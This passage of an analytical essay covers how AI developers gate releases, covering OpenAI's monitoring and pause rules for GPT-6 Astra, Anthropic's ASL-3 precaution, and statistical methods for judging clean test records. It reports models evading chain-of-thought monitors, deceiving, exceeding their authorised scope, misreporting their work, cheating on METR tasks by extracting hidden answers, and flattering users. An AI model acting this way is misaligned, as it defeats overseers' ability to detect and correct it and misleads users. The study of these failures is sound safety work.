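| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 18 August | It announces new monitoring rules and keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts that run |
| 1 September | It designates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
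| 28 September | It confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Mid-November | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule. It did not stop all work on Astra. On 18 August, some of the model's training and testing already met the new requirements and was continuing, while much of the rest was waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new systems first. Read literally, the framework permits this, because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified a standard, and the company was writing and applying stricter controls at the time. But the framework specifies security controls only for the High level, so outsiders had no written standard for the Critical level to check the new controls against.

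OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August, 11 days after the first finding, OpenAI was still rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023. The threshold made the company act before it had worked out in detail what to do.

### The 30-minute rule

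OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the most precise signal in the episode. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

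Unlike the framework, this rule sets a deadline and a default. Tired or undecided staff end up pausing the run, whereas under most procedures they would let it continue. The rule also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

The two half-hours can add up to an hour between detection and pause, whereas a coding agent deleted the PocketOS database in nine seconds. OpenAI seems to have shortened this delay since. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that under the November scheme, research work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds don't include the time someone takes to decide to give the order.

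The rule may also not be firm. Fortune (2026) describes procedures that call for the teams to pause at once if they can't clear the alarm, whereas OpenAI writes that they are "expected to". OpenAI's announcement doesn't name anyone who may tell them to carry on, and a research director with a deadline could try to do so.

A larger weakness is that the monitoring relies partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Fortune points to research, some of it from Anthropic, which found that this text does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to reduce it. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued with the model, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had more control over its written reasoning and put less incriminating information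 there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Those tests were mostly artificial, and OpenAI otherwise found Astra better behaved than Sol. But a 30-minute deadline does not help when the monitors fail to raise an alert, and if this trend continues, the same monitoring will catch a smaller share of what later models do wrong.

### Designation and release

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to say that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra again beat its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.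 In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser's sandbox to run commands on the computer, and combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary account administrator rights.

One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and a company that wanted to keep its model below the threshold could have argued the point for months. OpenAI instead applied the stricter category, which is how one would want people to use their judgement when a threshold is vague.

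OpenAI again relied on judgement for its next decision, this time in favour of release. Under the framework, a Critical model may be released once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, against 59% for Sol. The framework commits OpenAI to setting a level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the announcement doesn't include a required refusal rate for Astra. Besides refusals, OpenAI relied on filters around the model, monitoring that could stop a task, and tighter limits on accounts it considered risky.

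OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company had introduced alignment tests that could block a model's internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before staff could widely run Astra as a coding agent. OpenAI also ran Astra through more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, where it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is a good result, but a comparison with Sol doesn't show whether either model was safe enough.

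OpenAI released the model two days after the designation. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers due to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI therefore staged access to the model and also withheld its most dangerous ability, the one that had triggered the threshold, from most customers.

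### The models that followed

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, and reports that the model had shown what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how accurately it reported what it had done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls the decision a delay and adds that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, a strength that OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised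 behaviour.

Unlike the Critical threshold, this signal concerned how the model behaved, and it compared that behavior with the last version's rather than with a fixed level. Such a comparison is easy to apply, and it stops a company from accepting a small decline at each release until the total is large. But it also passes a poor model if the last one was equally poor, and it may hold back a model that is safe enough if the last one was unusually good.

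Several academics welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly stated what the two evaluations meant, and warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared might not solve the problem. This warning applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about seven weeks later. If its developers knew which two tests had led OpenAI to halt 6.1, they had good reason to work on those tests, so better scores on new tests of the same behaviour would be much stronger evidence that the problem was solved than better scores on the old ones.

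### When the numbers looked good

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In an account published on 2 May, the company said its automated tests had looked good and a small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

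In the terms of the shop's table, a reader noticed the problem, but no measure, threshold or response was attached to what they noticed. None of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The measure that did count was also misleading, because people tend to approve of a model that flatters them. Trying the update on a small group first didn't help, since a larger group would have liked it for the same reason. The Preparedness Framework could not have caught the problem either, because it covers only harm on a vast scale.

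OpenAI responded by promising to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence for them is testers' impressions and the numbers look good. The rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the company has since built formal tests for at least some of these problems.

### When rivals do not stop

Even when a signal is clear, a company may decide that acting on it would do more harm than good. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing the training of stronger models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. It had also found its thresholds harder to apply than expected, because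 tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed one, and it thought that no single company might be able to put some of the strongest safeguards in place. The new version relies more on regular public risk reports and on recommendations for the whole industry.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, liked the emphasis on open reporting but told *Time* that without sharp thresholds the danger might rise slowly, with no single moment setting off an alarm. The change also removes the promise to pause in the one situation where keeping it would have put Anthropic at a disadvantage, since a company that is well ahead, or whose rivals have also stopped, needs little persuading to pause.

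OpenAI's two-week pause is some evidence that a company can stop alone and survive, though the pause was short and OpenAI continued a good deal of work during it. Anthropic saw no need to follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes its guardrails prevent the kinds of behaviour that might require such a pause.

The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements in a risk area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous ability protects fewer people once anyone can get it elsewhere. That is sound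 as far as it goes, but being "more protective" requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards, so the decision depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own estimate of the overall risk. A rival's carelessness can also be a reason for more caution, since two dangerous models give attackers two chances. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September announcements about Astra.

When OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, it also removed persuasion from the risks covered, saying that persuasion risks need to be addressed at the level of society. Fortune (2025) quotes a critic who was glad overall to see the document updated but thought the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". If a company is free to remove a risk category, it can avoid a signal in that category without breaking its own rules.

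### Fixed limits and judgement

A limit fixed in advance is harder to loosen for a particular product, because people chose it before they knew which product it would delay. It also helps employees raise concerns, since a tester can report that a model failed a required test instead of having to argue with the launch team that the model feels wrong.

A precise limit can measure the wrong thing, as approval ratings did for GPT-4o, or arrive too late. For example, OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement has a numerical version, in which the model makes a generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. By the time anyone could confirm this, the company would have gone through several generations at a pace that, according to the framework, may be too fast for its oversight. The other version is a research agent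 better than any human scientist. That could serve as an early warning, but people will disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

Limits also become outdated. Once a model has a perfect score on a hacking benchmark, the benchmark can't measure how much better the next model is. OpenAI's framework treats any single measurement of a model's ability as a minimum, since better tools may draw out more later.

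Judgement can cover these gaps, as it did in August when OpenAI acted on a possibility, but it is least trustworthy when it favours the people exercising it. The GPT-4o update and Anthropic's change of policy both moved towards what was commercially easier. This makes them hard to distinguish from decisions made in bad faith, though it doesn't prove that either was.

One way to combine preset thresholds with judgement is to let people hold a system back on judgement alone, but not widen its authority that way. Anyone with relevant knowledge could pause the system or keep it at its current stage because of a worry, without having to prove it. Widening its authority would require both meeting the thresholds and the agreement of the people reading the results. Anyone who wanted to go ahead despite a missed threshold would have to publish the reason first. This would cause some needless delays,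 and in a shop, clerks who feared for their jobs might pause the system often. The shop could limit how many pauses each person gets, or require someone else to confirm a pause within a day.

### Who checks from outside

Most of the people these schemes name to review the evidence work for the organisation whose system they are reviewing. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing of a model's abilities "when available and feasible", if the company decides that a release warrants it. Its Safety Advisory Group may ask for independent opinions but doesn't have to. For Astra, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations, without giving them a say over release.

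Outsiders can produce evidence that a company has not looked for or would read differently. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Some models tried to set up false identities online or slip harmful code into a public software project. Mythos 5 accounted for most of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. About a week later, Anthropic expressed confidence in its guardrails. The test results cast some doubt on that confidence, although models in such tests often run without all the protections they have in normal use. A count like this would be a good basis for an escalation signal because neither company controls it.

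California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which gives written thresholds some legal force but also gives companies a reason to make them vague. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Governments can also stop a release outright, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June, but that order did not rest on a previously published threshold.

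OpenAI has more recently proposed limits that all the leading developers would share. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, a summary of 1 December, describes a plan in which developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards at each successive threshold before going further. The first check would be how well people can monitor a model, which had declined in Astra. A shared rule would address Anthropic's main reason for giving up its own commitment, since no developer would have to stop alone. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or what a developer must do to pass it.

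## How long to watch, and what a clean record shows

Whoever sets a gate has to choose how many cases to check as well as a pass mark. A small sample is enough to reveal common errors. If a refund agent gets one request in 20 wrong, a clerk who checks a hundred requests will almost certainly find a few errors. Rare, serious failures are harder to detect because none may occur during the whole observation-only phase, and someone then has to decide how much evidence of safety the clean record provides.

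### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has handled n cases without a failure, and each case had the same chance p of failing, whatever happened in the others. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)^n. This shrinks as p grows, so a high failure rate is hard to reconcile with a clean record. By convention, statisticians put the upper limit at the value of p that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

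(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000.

Medicine has used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it when some were claiming that keyhole operations caused no deaths. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies apply it, as regulators require, to side effects that never appeared in a trial.

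The 0.3% limit means that if the agent failed in 0.3% of cases or more, a record this clean would turn up at most about one time in 20. It isn't an estimate of the true failure rate, which may be zero. When there have been no failures, the limit depends only on how many cases people have watched, so an excellent agent and a mediocre one that have each handled 100 cases without a failure both get a limit of 3%.

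The same formula gives the number of cases needed to catch a rare failure. If an agent fails in 0.01% of cases, 1,000 cases have only about a 10% chance of including a failure, and it takes about 30,000 to raise that chance to 95%. A shop with 1,000 refund requests a month would need two and a half years to see that many. If the shop instead stops watching after 1,000 clean cases and handles 12,000 more in the next year, a failure rate at the upper limit would produce 36 failures, which the shop could tolerate if each were a wrong refund of $40 but not if each were a deleted database.

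### 275 million miles

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper on driverless cars by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher.

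That is the easiest version of the problem. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distance needed to measure the cars' failure rate to within 20%, and the distance needed to show that it was 20% better than the human rate. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour:

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
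| No worse than people, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| 20% better than people | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

A single death would raise the first figure from 275 million miles to about 435 million. If the cars were only 5% better than people, proving it would take 215 billion miles. The human benchmark has also changed, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles became safer.

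If a car completes California's 50,000 miles with a safety driver and never crashes, we can conclude by the rule of three only that it crashes less than about once in 17,000 miles. People have a reported crash about once in 526,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release. They recommended adding simulations and pilot studies, along with rules designed to change as evidence comes in.

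### What breaks the rule

The rule of three works only if the cases are independent, they resemble future cases, and somebody notices every failure. Observation phases for AI systems often meet none of these conditions.

The simplest problem is that cases may be related. If the shop's 1,000 clean requests came from 100 customers who made ten each, and the agent handles all of one customer's requests in the same way, the shop has in effect seen only 100 cases, and the upper limit is 3%, not 0.3%. Similarly, if a laboratory runs 50 test prompts 20 times each, the repeats show how consistently the model answers those prompts, but very little about how it would answer a 51st.

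A clean record also covers only the conditions in which it was collected. In a discussion of the RAND study on an engineers' mailing list, one member calculated that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough to match the human crash rate. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this held only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers faced. Driving a million miles on dry roads doesn't show how a car handles snow. Similarly, a refund agent could run for eleven months without trouble and still be untested in the weeks after Christmas.

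Strictly, a new version of a model starts with no record. Most teams carry over some of the old record, which is reasonable after a small change, but the rule of three can't be used to calculate how much. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, METR instead estimated the highest level of ability that OpenAI might reach over the following six months, then assessed whether a model at that level could be dangerous. A finding that it could not would also cover the next few versions, but only if progress stays within the estimate.

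Some failures appear only in long tasks, and testers have few of those. Long tasks also take time to run. If each takes ten hours, 30,000 of them take 34 years one after another, or four months with 100 running at a time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted it as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% range from 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. Another two weeks of testing on the same tasks would probably not have helped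 much, because METR needed more long tasks that the model couldn't cheat on.

The hardest condition to check is that people see the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If monitoring catches only a share d of failures, the upper limit becomes 3/(d × n), so a monitor that catches half of them doubles the limit. If a model can tell when people are watching and fails only when they are not, d is zero and there is no upper limit.

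GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught this and that OpenAI had reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to evade detection. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it makes clean records and bad ones equally hard to interpret. Testers therefore need separate evidence of how well the monitoring works, which they can get by planting failures and counting how many the monitors find. If the monitors find 40 out of 50, d is about 80%, at least for failures that resemble the planted ones.

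### Forecasting from near misses

A clean record doesn't distinguish a prompt that nearly produced a dangerous answer from one that never could. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability, however small, that the model produces the bad output for each test prompt. In most of their experiments, they calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word of a particular harmful answer, so they don't have to wait for the answer to appear.

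Jones and colleagues then look at how the worst prompt's chance of producing a bad answer rises as the number of prompts grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst 1% of 1,000 prompts each have at least a 10^−6 chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst 0.1% have at least a 10^−4 chance. Someone who tried every prompt once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But going from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and the researchers found that it tends to keep shrinking by the same proportion with each further tenfold step. The next two steps would take it to about 2.7 and then 1.8, so the worst prompt among 100,000 would have roughly a one-in-60 chance of producing the bad answer.

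When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Even a forecast that is off by a factor of ten can reveal a problem that a clean test would have missed. Across a wider set of tests, though, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. Each forecast depends on the ten worst prompts in the test, so an unlucky sample can make it wrong. The method also assumes that real prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and that attackers don't learn from their failures. The refund agent's customers would break that assumption, because they tell each other which photographs it accepts.

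### Checking until the agent passes

Even a sound test can mislead people who repeat it until they get the result they want. Suppose the shop will let its agent pay refunds once a clerk checks 60 of its decisions and finds no errors. By the rule of three, this should exclude an error rate of 5% or more. An agent that makes errors 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance of passing. If it fails, the manager waits a week and tries 60 new cases. The agent has a 38% chance of passing at least once within ten weeks and a 91% chance within a year, even though it hasn't improved.

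The same thing happens on a smaller scale when people add cases to a single set of results and test it again. A shop could fairly require 59 cases with no errors, or 93 with at most one. Either test alone gives the 5% agent no more than a 5% chance of passing. But if the manager checks after 59 cases and, if there was an error, checks again after 93, the chance rises to 7.5%.

A group-sequential test corrects for this by fixing the number of looks in advance and making each one stricter. The shop could pass the agent after 77 cases with no errors, or after 96 with at most one. The total chance of a false pass is now 4.9%. The test takes somewhat longer, and nobody may add a third look because the second was disappointing.

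With an anytime-valid test, the manager can look after every case and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. One such test is an imaginary bet, starting with $1, that the agent's error rate is below 5%. Each correct decision multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each error multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The 0.99 and 0.01 come from guessing that a good agent makes errors 1% of the time. If the true error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, the bet loses money on average. A player in a fair game has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however long they play. So the shop can pass the agent whenever the stake reaches $20, and an agent with a 5% error rate will pass at most 5% of the time.

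An agent with no errors reaches $20 after 73 cases, compared with 59 in the single test. If it makes one error, it needs 113 cases in total. In these examples, the shop therefore needs at most a few dozen extra cases to be able to check the results at any time, which is a small addition for a manager who would have checked early anyway.

Both methods assume that the agent stays the same. In practice, when an agent fails, the team usually rewrites its instructions and tries again, and each new version has its own chance of a false pass. If 20 poor versions each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. A stricter team could allow the first version a 2.5% chance of a false pass, the second 1.25%, and so on, halving it each time. The total chance would never exceed 5%, but a team that kept failing would need longer and longer tests, which is probably appropriate.

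### When another month is worth it

More cases always lower the upper limit, so the limit alone can't determine when to stop watching. Another period of watching is worthwhile as long as the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than the loss from delaying the agent's useful work. That expected harm is the chance that a fault exists, times the chance that another period would reveal it, times the damage it would do in live use.

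The following numbers are invented. The shop thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent has a serious fault. Such a fault would show up in one case in 1,000 and cost $50,000 if the agent went live with it. The shop can watch 1,000 cases a month, so each month has a 63% chance of revealing the fault if it exists. Each month of delay costs $2,000 in clerks' time.

| Clean months so far | Chance that the fault exists | Expected loss prevented by another month | Cost of another month |
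|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $6,320 | $2,000 |
| 1 | 8.4% | $2,660 | $2,000 |
| 2 | 3.3% | $1,030 | $2,000 |

The shop should watch for two months and then let the agent start. If the fault would cost $2 million instead, the same calculation gives six months. The wait only triples even though the damage is forty times as great, because each clean month cuts the remaining chance of a fault by more than half.

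That works only for faults that a month of watching has a good chance of revealing. If the $2 million fault showed up in one case in 100,000, each month of watching would have a 1% chance of revealing it, and by the same calculation the agent would stay idle for almost seven years. Rather than wait, the shop would do better to reduce the damage, for example by capping daily payments or holding each refund overnight.

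*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the rule of three's upper limit in such a calculation, in order to be safe, can backfire, and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative". Suppose a clerk has made one error in 10,000 refunds, and an agent has made none in 1,000. If the shop compares the clerk's record with the agent's upper limit, the agent looks 30 times worse, even though the shop has never seen it make a mistake. The upper limit is a high error rate that the evidence can't rule out. The shop should weigh it against the other possible rates, using whatever else it knows about similar agents.

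### What waiting is worth when an action is final

Waiting is worth more when nobody can reverse the next step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent proposes to delete an old archive. Deleting it saves the shop $10,000 if the shop never needs the archive again, but there is a 20% chance that the shop will need it and lose $30,000. Deleting now is therefore worth $2,000 on average. If the shop can first spend $1,000 on a month of checks that will show whether it needs the archive, it deletes only when that is safe and gains $7,000 on average. Economists call the extra $5,000 the option value of waiting.

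If the shop could restore the archive for a net loss of $2,000, deleting now would be worth $7,600, and it would be better to delete now and restore the archive if necessary. So making actions reversible, as Railway does by holding deletions for 48 hours, also shortens how long it makes sense to observe before acting. The option value comes entirely from what the shop learns, so if it learned nothing from the month of checks, waiting would only waste $1,000.

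Delay can also cause irreversible harm. People may die while a hospital tests a tool that would have saved them, or while regulators hold back safer cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Kalra and David Groves built to compare 500 possible futures. In one, driverless cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, improve as they cover more miles, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every future the researchers tried, and in most futures it also saved more in the short term.

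The result depends heavily on the cars improving with use and on the first ones being 10% safer. Nobody could confirm that safety margin by driving, because the formula in *Driving to Safety* gives about 51 billion miles for a 10% improvement in the death rate, which would take a fleet of 100 cars more than 2,000 years. If the first cars were instead 10% more dangerous, early introduction would cause more deaths at first, and a company that believed its own estimate might not find out for years. RAND also notes that a bad crash could turn the public against the technology and stop its progress. Kalra thought the right moment was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the work.

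The study makes a good case against demanding near-perfection from a system that replaces something dangerous. It applies less well to a refund agent, where delay costs money and clerks already do the job well, or to a model that could cause a new kind of disaster.

### How long testers actually get

AI companies rarely publish a calculation of this kind, and outside testers mostly work to the launch date. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that its author compiled with an AI model and spot-checked, also mentions AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, which says that at least 20 business days are often necessary for substantially new systems. Actual periods have usually been shorter. These are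 some of OpenAI's models:

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks of work, with access from 4 weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report |

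Of these, only GPT-5 reached the European figure. METR received access four weeks (20 business days) before release, though its evaluation took three weeks.

The most recent case shows that a short test can find problems. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether the model would help someone evade screening for dangerous biological material. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request on the same test. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

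Four days were enough to find the failure because it was so common. The updated configurations arrived on 6 November, a week before SecureBio delivered its final report and 11 days before the public release. Because OpenAI made the change after learning of the failure, a perfect score on the same test is weaker evidence than a perfect score on new requests would be. SecureBio's report also concerns biological misuse, so it can't replace a test of how the model behaves when it works alone for days.

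The number of days a test lasts is a poor measure of how much evidence it produces. A laboratory with enough computing power can run a million short prompts in an afternoon. Testers need the days for work that is harder to speed up, such as designing tasks, fixing faulty tests and reading what the model did. The European minimum of about four weeks is also too short to watch an agent finish a job that takes a month.

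METR has partly moved away from testing models against a launch deadline. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two broader assessments in 2026, one from February to March and the other from August to October, alongside METR's reports on single models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says the first covered 16 February to 16 March and was published on 19 May. These assessments can examine incidents from weeks of real internal work, which testers never see when they have a new model and a deadline. But the public read about the mid-March models in late May, about two weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.

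## Saying what cannot yet be concluded

Testers who have a new model for eight or eighteen days usually leave some questions open, and whoever publishes the results has to describe what is still unknown. Suppose the refund shop will accept at most one wrong refund in 100, and a clerk checks 100 of the agent's decisions without finding an error. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3%, so the manager can't claim to have shown that it is below 1%. Reporting only that the clerk found no errors would be accurate, but the shop couldn't tell from that whether the agent is good enough. The manager could instead report that the shop can't yet rule out an error rate above 1%. From this the shop can work out that it needs another 200 cases without an error to bring the limit down to 1%.

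The agent's role in the meantime depends on the burden of proof. If the shop can restrict the agent only after someone shows that it is unsafe, the agent can start paying refunds now, because nobody has seen it make an error. If someone has to show that it is safe first, it keeps drafting until the clerk has checked the other 200 cases.

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. This margin makes sense because tests can miss some of what a model can do.

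### The Claude Opus 4 precaution

Anthropic first released a model under these stronger safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. A model would reach the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company's previous best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need the stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, but had improved on some tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Anthropic therefore decided to prepare these safeguards for its next top model, whether or not that model turned out to need them. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed differently in kind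 from any model they had tested before.

| Question | Anthropic's answer in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Was Claude 3.7 Sonnet far enough below the threshold? | Yes |
| Did Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model than Opus 4, come near it? | No |
| Had Opus 4 crossed it? | Not determined |
| Did Opus 4 need the still stricter ASL-4 safeguards? | No |

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon. It had found that the model was better than its predecessor at related tasks, and that it could no longer say the model was safely below the threshold. It also noted that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to tell whether the model has crossed it. If safeguards were applied only after a model was shown to have crossed the threshold, the models most likely to be dangerous would therefore go longest without them.

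The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of content, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic wanted to stop jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) that could reliably extract long sequences of help, rather than single facts that anyone can look up. To protect the model's weights, it required two people to authorise access and limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a file as large as the weights would take a long time to steal. The safeguards required some extra computing and blocked some questions from people with legitimate reasons to ask. Anthropic said it might return to the older safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

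A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered how treating a model as if it had reached the threshold differs from saying that it has. For someone using Opus 4, there was no difference. But a company that has only taken a precaution still has to find out whether the model has reached the threshold, and can lift the safeguards if it has not. The precaution also does not prove that Opus 4 could help build a weapon.

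Anthropic's assessments of later models have not fully answered the question. In 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having a similar ability, which it now calls CB-1. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and that it has conservatively treated earlier models as if they did. Yet in the card's summary, it states without qualification that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic also says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the necessary safeguards are in place. That is a sensible use of its experts' time, but a provisional measure can then become permanent without anyone having settled whether the model crossed the threshold.

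### Safety cases and inability arguments

A company that wants to rule out a danger can make a safety case, the kind of structured argument that California requires for driverless cars. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for hacking risks. It breaks the main claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each. The developer describes how someone could use the model to cause harm, chooses tasks that stand in for the steps of such an attack, and reports how the model does on them.

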